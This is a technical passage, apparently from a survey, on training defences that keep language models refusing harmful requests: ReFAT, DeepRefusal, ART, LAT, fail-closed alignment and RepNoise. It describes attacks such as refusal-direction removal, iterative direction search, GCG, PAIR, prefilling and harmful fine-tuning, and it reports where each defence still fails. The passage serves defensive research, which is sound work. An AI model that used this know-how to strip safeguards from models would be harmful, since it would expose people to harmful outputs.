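\mathcal{L} = {} & -p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y \mid x,\, H(x)-R)\big] \\
& -(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y \mid x,\, H(x))\big] \\
& -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y \mid x,\, H(x))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

$H(x)$ stands for the prompt's hidden states, $R$ for the refusal directions (one per layer), and $H(x)-R$ for the states after removal. The answer $y$ is a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful reply when it is harmless. The removal probability $p$ is 0.5, so about half of the refusal training happens without these directions. Yu and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between plain harmful requests and attacked ones.

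Training proceeds as follows:

1. Every 4 steps, sample 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute the difference in means at each layer.
2. For each batch, decide at random whether to apply removal. If so, remove the directions from the harmful requests' states in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. Compute the loss on harmful and harmless requests together and update the weights.

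Yu and colleagues re-estimate the direction regularly because fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so a direction measured at the start would go out of date. During training, they don't add back the average harmless component, because doing so slowed the process and improved the results only slightly. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed from its hidden states.

A training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass. LAT takes 11 of each, about nine times as many passes in total.

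Yu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that look risky. The "refusal training" rows below show models trained on the same data without any removal, which separates the effect of the data from that of the method. All figures are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three judge models.

| Model | Training | Direction removal | GCG | PAIR |
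|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 |
| | Refusal training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 |
| | ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 85.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| | Refusal training | 70.0 | 57.5 | 43.4 |
| | ReFAT | 21.1 | 16.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 7B | None added | 92.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 |
| | Refusal training | 44.2 | 54.7 | 29.5 |
| | ReFAT | 18.8 | 11.6 | 8.8 |

On Llama 3, extra refusal data alone gave almost no protection against direction removal, and nearly all of the gain came from training with the direction removed. On Gemma, the extra data alone more than halved the attack's success.

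The drops in attack success under GCG and PAIR are more interesting than those under direction removal, because ReFAT's training included no adversarial prompts. They support the idea that prompt attacks work partly by suppressing the refusal direction. But handwritten jailbreak templates succeeded on Gemma 9.9% of the time after both ReFAT and plain refusal training. With no attack, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests after ReFAT, compared with 4.9% after plain refusal training.

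The side effects were small. MMLU scores moved by less than a point on all three models. Mistral's compliance with harmless requests that look risky fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same figure as for refusal training, and compliance on the other two models hardly changed.

The comparisons with other defences favoured ReFAT in two ways. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's removal probability and choice of layers, but kept the published default settings for R2D2 and embedding-space training because small changes to those settings often hurt performance badly. ReFAT was also the only method trained on the direction-removal attack used in the tests.

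In sample answers from Yu and colleagues, the original Llama 3 with the direction removed tended to open in a cheerful, compliant tone and carry on with a harmful answer. The ReFAT version often opened in the same tone but then declined. This suggests that removing the direction still affected the first few words but didn't prevent the model from refusing later in the answer. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

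Some GCG prompts still broke the defended Llama 3. In the examples Yu and colleagues give, these prompts often made the model answer in another language, such as Italian, or in colloquial English. The researchers point out that the harmless prompts they used to estimate the refusal direction looked nothing like this, and they recommend estimating it from more varied text. If they are right, ReFAT protects best in the kinds of language for which the estimate is good.

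Independent support for ReFAT is also thin. Coalson and Hong, whose own method removes several directions, could not reliably reproduce it.

### DeepRefusal: random removal and compliant openings

ReFAT randomises the removal of the refusal direction once per batch. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, randomises it across layers and token positions, so the direction may be missing in one place and present in another. Training therefore favours later layers that rebuild a refusal signal lost in an earlier one. The method also trains the model to recover from answers that begin with harmful text. This addresses prefilling, which removing a direction at the end of the prompt may not.

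The paper varied the removal probability on Llama 3 8B. CodeAttack, one of the prompt attacks in the table, presents the request as code. All figures are percentages.

| Removal probability | Direction removal | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
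| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Prefilling attacks rarely worked even when the probability of disturbing the hidden states was 0, presumably because the training data already included compliant openings. Those openings did little against direction removal, which still succeeded 77.7% of the time at that setting.

As the probability rises, the prompt attacks weaken sooner than direction removal does. At 0.3, CodeAttack had almost stopped working and GCG's success rate had more than halved, but removing the direction still succeeded nearly three times in four. Its success rate collapsed between 0.3 and 0.5. A developer who tested the 0.3 model only with CodeAttack would have concluded that its refusals were robust. The results are also evidence against a simple version of the theory behind these defences, in which a prompt attack is just an indirect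 way of removing the direction. If it were, the two kinds of attack should have weakened together.

Perhaps the model only learns to make better use of the remaining copies of the signal when removal is occasional, and stops relying on the direction once removal is frequent enough. The table can't confirm this, since it contains only attack success rates and over-refusals.

With DeepRefusal, over-refusal rose from 20.0% to 28.5% when training removed the direction with a probability of 0.5, and to 49.5% when training always removed it. ReFAT's results on Llama 3 showed no such increase, but the two papers measured over-refusal on different models with different tests, so it isn't clear that DeepRefusal causes more over-refusal than ReFAT.

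ReFAT uses a separate direction for each layer and keeps re-estimating them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tried layer-specific directions and directions recomputed during training, and found that both gave a worse balance between robustness and general ability than a single fixed direction. On this evidence, re-estimating isn't necessary, at least when the removal varies in other ways, though the argument for it is plausible.

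### ART: training against the edited weights

An attacker with a copy of the weights would normally make the removal permanent. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) designed their defence, ART, around that version of the attack. Their paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, mostly tests other people's safeguards, including TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning. They propose ART as a repair and describe it as a first attempt.

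During training, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer, builds an edited copy of the model for each, and keeps the copy that finds harmful text easiest to produce. It then applies the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ART}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}_{\tilde\theta}(y^-) + \varepsilon\big)$$

where $\tilde\theta$ stands for the edited weights, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the harmful text $y^-$. Lowering this loss makes harmful text less likely. The logarithm keeps the pressure from running away: raising the cross-entropy from 1 to 4 lowers the loss by about 1.39, but raising it from 4 to 7 lowers it by only another 0.56. ART computes the gradient on the edited copy and applies it to the original weights. A second loss, on safe text and with the unedited model, preserves normal behaviour.

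On Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%, of prefilling from 20% to 5%, and of the two attacks combined from 96% to 67%. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful on a request if any of the many variants of removal they tried worked, so these rates are higher than a single attempt would give. The defended model refused 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, while the original refused none.

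The training also helped on Llama 3.1 8B, where direction removal succeeded 34 percentage points less often, but it did not make harmful fine-tuning any less effective. Applying ART on top of TAR gave some protection against both attacks, though direction removal still succeeded 67% of the time.

ART resembles ReFAT, but ReFAT rewards the model for refusing when the direction is missing, while ART penalises it for being able to produce harmful text. A model could avoid ART's penalty by becoming incoherent on harmful subjects once someone has edited it. That would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't mean that the model still refused after the edit. Attack success rates can't distinguish incoherence from refusal, because a judge marks both as safe.

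### LAT made refusal easier to locate

All of these methods were meant to make the model less dependent on one direction. LAT is the only one whose effect on the geometry of refusal has been examined in any detail. Abbas and colleagues found that it concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B instead of dispersing it. LAT also gave no measurable protection when the model's own refusal direction was removed. Only the embedding-trained model did clearly better than the chat model in that test.

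That advantage mostly disappears when the attacker uses a direction taken from another model. Abbas and colleagues also removed the chat model's direction and the LAT model's direction from each of the other models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | Chat model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
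| Chat model | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Removing the LAT model's direction reduced refusals the most in all three models. The embedding-trained model then refused only 13.7% of requests, about as few as the others. So it had not learned much of a backup for refusal. Averaging its own hidden states had given the attacker a poor estimate of the direction its refusals depended on, and the LAT model's direction was a better estimate.

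Abbas and colleagues suggest that training under disturbance concentrates refusal because LAT leads to a more comprehensive representation of it. The limit on the size of the disturbance offers a more specific explanation, though nobody has tested it. Suppose a model refuses when the component along some direction exceeds 1, and harmful prompts have a component of 3. A disturbance of length 2.5 can reduce this to 0.5, and the model complies. Training could build a second route to refusal, but it could also just raise the component from 3 to 10, so that the same disturbance leaves 7.5. The larger component protects against a disturbance of limited size but not against direction removal, which takes away the whole component whether it is 3 or 10.

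This would explain why LAT gave so little protection against direction removal in Yu and colleagues' test, and why ReFAT gave so much. Under ReFAT, strengthening the signal along the old direction brings no benefit in training.

The geometric evidence comes from one model and one form of LAT. Abbas and colleagues used the original method, an untargeted search at layer 4. The targeted version, which disturbs four layers, may have a different effect. Casper and colleagues had excluded attackers with access to hidden states, so LAT's weakness here does not mean it failed at its intended task.

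### What could carry refusal after ReFAT

Models trained with ReFAT or DeepRefusal can still refuse after losing an estimated refusal direction. The experiments don't establish that these models have several internal representations that are each sufficient to produce refusal.

Removing the difference-in-means direction at one layer makes the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts equal, because they differ only along that direction. A model that still refuses must be using something that doesn't show up in the averages, or information from another layer or token position.

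Suppose, for example, that harmless prompts produce the state (0, 0), requests about fraud (3, 2) and requests about weapons (3, −2). With equal numbers of each kind of harmful request, the average harmful state is (3, 0), and removing that direction leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2). These average to (0, 0), the same as harmless prompts, but each harmful prompt is still easy to recognise by the size of its second coordinate. ReFAT would reward a model for using that coordinate.

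The trained model has a backup if it goes on using both coordinates and either is enough for a refusal. But a model that ignored the first coordinate and relied entirely on the second would meet ReFAT's training objective equally well. It would still refuse after an attacker removed the difference in means, but would stop refusing if the attacker removed one other direction. The attacker could find that direction by averaging over fraud requests alone.

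A model could also pass the test without a backup by learning to treat signs of the disturbance as a reason to refuse. In ReFAT, and in LAT as Sheshadri and colleagues used it, only harmful requests have their states disturbed, and the right answer to them is always a refusal. This can't be the whole explanation for ReFAT's results, because ReFAT also reduced the success of GCG and PAIR, which don't tamper with the states directly. The version of removal used in its evaluation also differs slightly from the one used in training. Yu and colleagues don't report whether the defended model starts refusing harmless requests when the direction is removed from them, which would be a simple check.

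Yu and colleagues don't measure how refusal is arranged inside the model after training, or say whether they re-estimated the refusal direction on the defended model before the final attack. The results for the embedding-trained model show how much the choice of estimate can matter. Yu and colleagues also don't report removing several directions together, which would be the most direct test of whether refusal has real backups.

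## Removing several refusal directions in turn

A model can satisfy ReFAT's training objective by moving refusal from one direction to another, which an attacker can then find and remove. Coalson and Hong remove the new direction too, train again, and repeat this for ten rounds. They call the result fail-closed alignment, after systems that deny access when one of their parts fails. They describe ordinary refusal training as fail-open, because the model complies once one direction is removed.

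Brugere and colleagues describe an older method with a similar loop, iterative nullspace projection (2020). It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect an attribute, then projects the hidden states so that the classifier no longer works. This is meant to delete the attribute. Fail-closed training instead retrains the model after each projection so that it learns to refuse in another way, and the finished model runs with no directions removed.

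### The training loop

Each round has three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal, and add it to the set of directions from earlier rounds.
2. Remove the whole set from the hidden states of harmful prompts, at every layer and every token.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts despite the removal, while keeping its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

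The search starts from the difference in means and improves on it with the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

Directions in the set can overlap, so subtracting each one's component separately would take away the overlap twice. Coalson and Hong therefore compute perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space, and make them the columns of a matrix $Q_k$, where $k$ is the number of the round. The removal is then

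$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

With a single direction, this is ordinary direction removal. The safety loss is the negative log-probability of a refusal $y$, word by word, with the set removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, Q_k \text{ removed}\big)$$

On harmless prompts nothing is missing from the states, and a second loss compares the model with its original version $\theta_0$:

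$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the two losses.

The training data consist of 5,000 harmful prompts, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts that look risky. The original model writes nearly all the answers, and a keyword filter discards refusals of harmless prompts and compliant answers to harmful ones. Earlier defences mostly used answers from other models. Coalson and Hong argue that such answers differ from the model's own in tone and structure, so training partly teaches the new style instead of a new way to refuse. On Gemma 2 2B, using the model's own answers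 roughly halved attack success compared with ready-made answers. For Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B had to write the answers to the risky-looking harmless prompts because Llama 2 7B already refused too many of them.

### Two rounds in a small example

Suppose three coordinates of a model's hidden state could signal that a prompt is harmful. Harmless prompts produce (0, 0, 0), harmful ones produce (3, 0, 0), and the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2.

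In round one, the search finds the direction (1, 0, 0). Removing it turns the harmful state into (0, 0, 0), so the model complies and the safety loss is high. Training can lower the loss by adding a signal in the second coordinate. Harmful prompts now produce (3, 4, 0), and the model refuses when either of the first two coordinates exceeds 2. With the first direction removed, the state is (0, 4, 0), so the model still refuses.

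In round two, the search runs on this new model. Removing either coordinate alone would no longer work, but removing the diagonal direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) turns (3, 4, 0) into (0, 0, 0). The set now contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which are not orthogonal. The columns of $Q_2$ are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the removal erases the first two coordinates. The model can then refuse only by using the third coordinate, and training might leave it with harmful states of (3, 4, 5).

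Removing only the newest direction in round two would have made the task easier, because the model could have strengthened its old signal and produced (8, 4, 0). Removing the component along (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4, 0), and the first coordinate still exceeds 2. The model would then pass training without using the third coordinate, but it would stop refusing when an attacker removed both directions together.

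The model with harmful states of (3, 4, 5) survives the removal of both directions found in training, because (0, 0, 5) remains. But its three signals vary together, so an attacker who averages the hidden states of the finished model gets a direction proportional to (3, 4, 5), and removing that one direction erases all three.

### All ten directions at once

On Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong removed the first direction, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. Attack success rose from 0 to 1%. In the same test on a comparison model whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round, attack success rose steadily from 0 to 97%.

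They also added each direction separately to the hidden states of 200 harmless prompts. In the fail-closed model, five of the ten directions pushed compliance below 80%, and three pushed it below 10%. In the comparison model the counts were five and one.

The contrast under joint removal comes partly from the training. The last round trains the fail-closed model to refuse with these same ten directions missing, so the 1% mostly confirms that training achieved its objective. The comparison model was never trained under joint removal. The result shows that something outside the ten directions is enough to sustain refusal. It is less certain whether the ten could sustain refusal without it. The addition test suggests that three of them might, but adding a direction can induce refusal even if the model makes little use of it on real harmful prompts.

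The safety loss doesn't reward keeping the older routes either, since every later round removes them before computing the loss. Coalson and Hong therefore checked whether these routes survived in the finished versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Six of the ten directions in the 2B model and four of the ten in the 9B model still lowered compliance on harmless prompts to below 80%, and two in each model lowered it to below 10%.

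The directions vary widely in how active they are on harmful prompts. In Llama 3 8B, directions one to five had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the hidden states of harmful prompts, two to three times their similarities with those of harmless prompts. Directions six to ten had similarities of about zero. Coalson and Hong conjecture that the later rounds made the model represent refusal in some nonlinear way, which a search for single directions can't capture.

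That would fit the joint-removal result, but the similarity measurements may instead reflect noise. They used only the part of each direction that lay outside the space of the earlier ones, and the search accepted a direction of length 1 as new even if that part had a length of only 0.00001. If the later directions overlapped heavily with earlier ones, the part that was measured may have been little more than noise. It can't all have been noise, because eight of the ten directions, including at least three of the last five, were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

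Among prompt attacks, GCG reduced the activity of the first five directions by 10 to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced the first two by 53 to 58% and the next three by 25 to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses all the directions simultaneously. These attacks did weaken all five, but none reduced any direction by more than 58%.

### Estimating a new direction on the finished model

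In a separate test, the attacker estimates one direction on the defended model, using a difference in means or the gradient search, and removes it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed on Llama 3 8B. Recovery training fine-tunes a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

| Defence | Difference in means | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 93.0 |
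| Recovery training | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Embedding-space training | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| LAT | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0 | 37.5 |
| Fail-closed | 0.0 | 17.0 |

Removing one newly optimised direction broke the fail-closed model on 17% of prompts, while removing all ten training directions together broke it on 1%. A developer who tested only the training directions would therefore have missed most of the remaining weakness. Removing the difference in means broke the model on 0% of prompts, which rules out the simple arrangement in the toy example, where averaging recovers every signal at once.

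Two simpler defences did about as well on this model, but fail-closed training was more consistent across models. On Llama 2 7B and the two Gemma models, neither kind of removal succeeded against it more than 1.5% of the time. On Gemma 2 9B, recovery training let through 42.5% of prompts after the difference in means was removed, and embedding-space training let through 25.0% after the gradient search.

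A determined attacker would remove one refusal direction, estimate another from the modified model, remove that too, and continue until refusal fails. Coalson and Hong don't report such a test, but *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) reports one for individual neurons. Its defence keeps the original refusal neurons switched off during training and randomly disables others, so that refusal doesn't come to depend on one replacement group. After each removal, the simulated attacker found and removed the neurons that had become dominant in refusal. Other neurons in various layers took over, and attack success stayed low as the removals accumulated. This test is harder than removing components already known from training, but refusal that withstands the removal of neurons may not withstand the removal of directions.

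### Prompt attacks

Coalson and Hong designed the method to defend against prompt attacks, and most of their evaluation tests it against these. The six attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, HumanJailbreaks, persuasive rewording and FlipAttack, which scrambles the request. They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each defended model, so those attacks could adapt to the defence. The figures are average attack success rates in per cent.

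| Model | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Across all models and attacks, the average was 1.6% for fail-closed training, 2.1% for LAT and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. Fail-closed training's difference from DeepRefusal was statistically significant, but its difference from LAT was not (adjusted p = 0.051), and LAT had the lower average on the two largest models.

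The comparison also gave fail-closed training a small advantage. Coalson and Hong chose, from ten checkpoints, the one that best resisted the attacks on 50 held-out prompts. For this selection, they left out GCG and used attack prompts generated against the undefended model. For the other defences, they used published models or trained new ones with the recommended settings.

Fail-closed training did best against PAIR, which never succeeded more than 4.0% of the time. Every other defence had at least one model on which PAIR succeeded at least 17.5% of the time, which was LAT's worst result. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning many refusal directions widens the range of things a model treats as harmful, so that it catches harm hidden in a fictional setting. On Llama 2 7B, some of the resistance to PAIR may be general caution, since the model also refused many more harmless requests after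 training.

The defence was weakest against FlipAttack on Gemma 2 9B, where the attack succeeded 21.5% of the time. That is far below the undefended model's 82.0%, but LAT and DeepRefusal both reduced the rate to zero. Coalson and Hong wonder whether a more capable model is better at unscrambling the request. They also note that the attack succeeded only 3.0% of the time on the larger Qwen model, so Gemma may be an outlier.

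Removing the whole set of directions in each round matters less against prompt attacks than the joint-removal test might suggest. On Gemma 2 2B, the version that removed only the latest direction had an average attack success rate under 10% across four attacks. This was five times the rate for the version that removed the whole set, but far below the undefended model's 54.8%. Most of the protection against prompt attacks therefore didn't require removing the whole set. However, the joint-removal comparison used Llama 3 8B, and the two models may differ.

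### Over-refusal and other costs

The next table shows the percentage of 50 risky-looking but harmless prompts that each model answered. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Model | No defence | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72 | 10 | 60 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 60 | 70 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 76 | 34 | 88 |
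| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 74 | 62 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94 | 86 | 72 | 96 |

Fail-closed training did better than LAT on all five models, although compliance still fell by 26 percentage points on Llama 2 7B and 24 on Gemma 2 9B. All five models answered at least 96% of ordinary instructions. These results support the method more strongly than its attack success rates do, because LAT is only slightly worse on those.

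DeepRefusal's over-refusal rate rose to nearly half when its training always removed the direction. Fail-closed training removes directions from every harmful example but avoids most of this over-refusal, and the divergence term is probably much of the reason. Without the term, Gemma 2 2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts. Doubling the term's weight from the standard setting raised compliance to 94.5%, with attack success still at 1.8%.

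General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy over six tests fell from 61.2 to 61.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 61.2 to 60.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Finding the directions by plain differences in means instead gave equally low attack success on Gemma 2 2B but lowered accuracy by another 5.1 points, perhaps because averages include concepts the model uses for other purposes.

A training step takes about two forward and two backward passes, compared with eleven of each for LAT. Ten rounds may also be more than necessary, since attack success on Gemma 2 2B stopped falling after the seventh. Training that model on a quarter of the data raised attack success only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

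The results carried over to a more recent model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, where average attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.9% in the fail-closed version. DeepRefusal lowered it to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 38% of the harmless prompts that looked risky, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

### Prefilling and changes to the weights

Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the results varied widely between models. After training, the attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on the two Gemma models and Qwen, and 83.5 to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, depending on the length of the prefilled text.

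Llama 3 8B is also the model that refused with all ten directions removed. Spreading refusal over several directions evidently doesn't spread it over token positions. The training removes directions at every token, but its target answers refuse from the first word, so the model never practises stopping an answer that began compliantly. DeepRefusal includes that practice, and prefilling almost never worked against it on the same base model.

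Coalson and Hong also switched off neurons, using Wei and colleagues' procedure for finding those that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. In three of four undefended models, attack success reached at least 85% before accuracy had dropped by 8%. The defended models lost about 19% of their accuracy before attack success passed 85%. Coalson and Hong interpret this as greater redundancy among neurons. It could equally mean that refusal now shares more neurons with ordinary abilities, so that removing it would reduce accuracy even if no other neurons could produce refusals.

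They did not test harmful fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt that redundant directions would help much against it. An attacker who removes directions has to find each route to refusal, but fine-tuning on harmful examples adjusts whichever weights prevent compliance, so it can weaken all the routes at once or alter a later step they share. When Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B, including versions with ReFAT and LAT, every one ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score on a scale from 0 to 1. Their experiments did not include fail-closed alignment.

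## Removing harmful information from the hidden states

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to defend a model against harmful fine-tuning by removing the information it needs to write harmful answers. Before releasing the weights, the developer uses their method, RepNoise, to scramble the hidden states the model forms when it produces harmful text.

The reasoning starts from evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place. Wei and colleagues had traced refusal to a small share of the weights, and other researchers had used probes to argue that safety training bypasses harmful representations without replacing them. If that is right, an attacker can fine-tune the model to use those representations again without teaching it anything new.

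### Four conditions for a defence

The attacker in this work has the weights and a set of harmful questions with compliant answers. An attack succeeds when the model's harmfulness score passes a threshold that the developer chose in advance. Rosati and colleagues judge a defence by four "immunization conditions", which they had set out in an earlier paper:

- Resistance: the attacker should need as many training steps as possible to push the score past the threshold.
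- Stability: before any attack, the model should perform about as well on ordinary tasks as the undefended model.
- Generalization: the defence should hold against harmful examples that the developer did not train on.
- Trainability: the model should learn harmless tasks as well as before, in about the same number of steps.

Resistance here means that retraining the model takes more data and computing power, since an attacker with enough of both can retrain any model. Without the trainability condition, a developer could achieve resistance by releasing weights that nobody can usefully train.

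### The loss

RepNoise minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{harmless}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \mu\,\log \ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of each term. The training data pair each harmful question with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. The loss $\ell_{\text{harmless}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the safe answers, so minimising it preserves them. The loss $\ell_{\text{harmful}}$ measures how badly it predicts the harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. The logarithm stops this term from dominating the others. The noise term $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the hidden states on harmful answers are from random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

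In theory, that distance would be a KL divergence, but computing one requires the full distribution of harmful states and the developer has only samples. Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. For harmful states $z$ and noise draws $g$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,g)]$$

The kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 when two points coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. With one-dimensional states, $\sigma = 1$ and noise draws of −1 and 1, the squared discrepancy is about 1.43 if two harmful states are both 3. Moving both to 0 matches the average of the noise but only lowers the discrepancy to 0.35, because the two states are still the same. The discrepancy reaches zero when the states are −1 and 1. Minimising it therefore requires matching the spread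 of the noise as well as its centre.

Rosati and colleagues compute the noise term at every layer. They apply it to the update $m^{(l)}$ before the layer's small network adds it to the residual stream, because the hidden states of neighbouring layers are much alike after the addition. They also compute the harmful loss at every layer, by feeding each layer's output into the step that normally turns the final hidden state into word probabilities. A mask excludes the question from both terms, since the model still has to understand a harmful request to decline it. After the strongest attack in the main experiment, harmfulness was 0.12 with the full method, but 0.74 without the mask and 0.65 without the layer-by-layer harmful loss.

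### How far the information argument goes

Rosati and colleagues justify the loss with information theory. Call the text $X$, the hidden states $Z$ and the model's predictions $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the amount that knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, and it is zero when the two are independent. Since predictions depend on the text only through the hidden states, they can't contain more information about it than the states do:

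$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Driving $I(X;Z)$ to zero on harmful text would therefore leave the model nothing to predict from. To connect this to fine-tuning, the paper borrows a formula for how likely training is to travel from the released weights $\theta_0$ to harmful weights $\theta_*$:

$$p \approx e^{-[L(\theta_*) - L(\theta_0)]} \times \text{reachability}$$

$L$ is the loss on harmful text. Reachability is a sum over the possible training paths. In this account, it shrinks as the gradients along those paths grow. According to the paper's theorem, the weights that minimize $I(X;Z)$ also minimize $p$.

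Several steps in this argument are weak. The simplified formula drops the randomness of training and a term for how gradients spread out or converge, which Rosati and colleagues admit might play a major role. As printed, the exponential also weakens their case. If the harmful loss is 2 at release and 0.5 after a successful attack, the factor is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Raising the loss at release to 5 makes the factor about 90, so harmful weights become more likely unless reachability falls enough to offset this increase, which the proof doesn't establish.

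The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so reducing $I(X;Z)$ from 10 bits to 5 need not affect a model that uses 2 bits for its predictions.

A more basic problem is that the noise term can be low even when the hidden states have lost no information. A model without random components always produces the same hidden state for the same text, whereas MMD compares the pooled states of many texts with Gaussian noise. Suppose a model assigned each harmful text its own fixed state, drawn once from the Gaussian. The pooled states would look like noise, but each state would still identify its text exactly. Scrambled states might still be hard for later layers to use, which could slow an attacker down, but that is a weaker claim than removal.

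### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

The main experiment used Llama 2 7B chat and BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm. Rosati and colleagues trained the model with each defence, fine-tuned it on harmful answers, then used a classifier to score its replies to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). They used three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

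| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Harmful and harmless losses, no noise | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Security vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Extra refusal training did not help, and after the smallest attack it left the model more harmful than an undefended one. Security vectors worked well at the lowest learning rate, but they require the developer to control the fine-tuning, so they can't protect published weights.

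The figures for RepNoise are a best case because the defence's training used the same examples as the attack. Within BeaverTails, this overlap made little difference. Harmfulness stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 when the defence and the attack used separate halves of the dataset, and it reached at most 0.14 when the attack used a kind of harm left out of the defence's training.

The noise term did not protect the model on its own. Without the harmful loss, the smallest attack raised harmfulness to 0.77, well above the undefended model's 0.47. The theory does not easily explain this result, since adding noise is the step meant to remove the harmful information.

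RepNoise met the stability and trainability conditions fairly well. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 46 to 45%, and the defended model did as well as the original at learning five harmless tasks that involved turning descriptions into structured data. But its rate of full compliance with harmless questions that look risky fell from 88 to 71%, mostly because it now hedged or partly refused. Harmless training could also weaken the defence. A small harmful fine-tuning run produced a harmfulness of 0.08 before the model was trained on one of the five tasks, and 0.27 afterwards.

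The method also kept harmfulness at or below 0.12 on Llama 2 13B and four smaller Qwen models. Some of these scores are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the lowest ones often came from models that had stopped producing coherent text during the attack.

### Evidence for depth

Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to "depth", meaning that RepNoise removes harmful information at every layer. This claim is the most relevant to whether training can spread a safeguard through a model.

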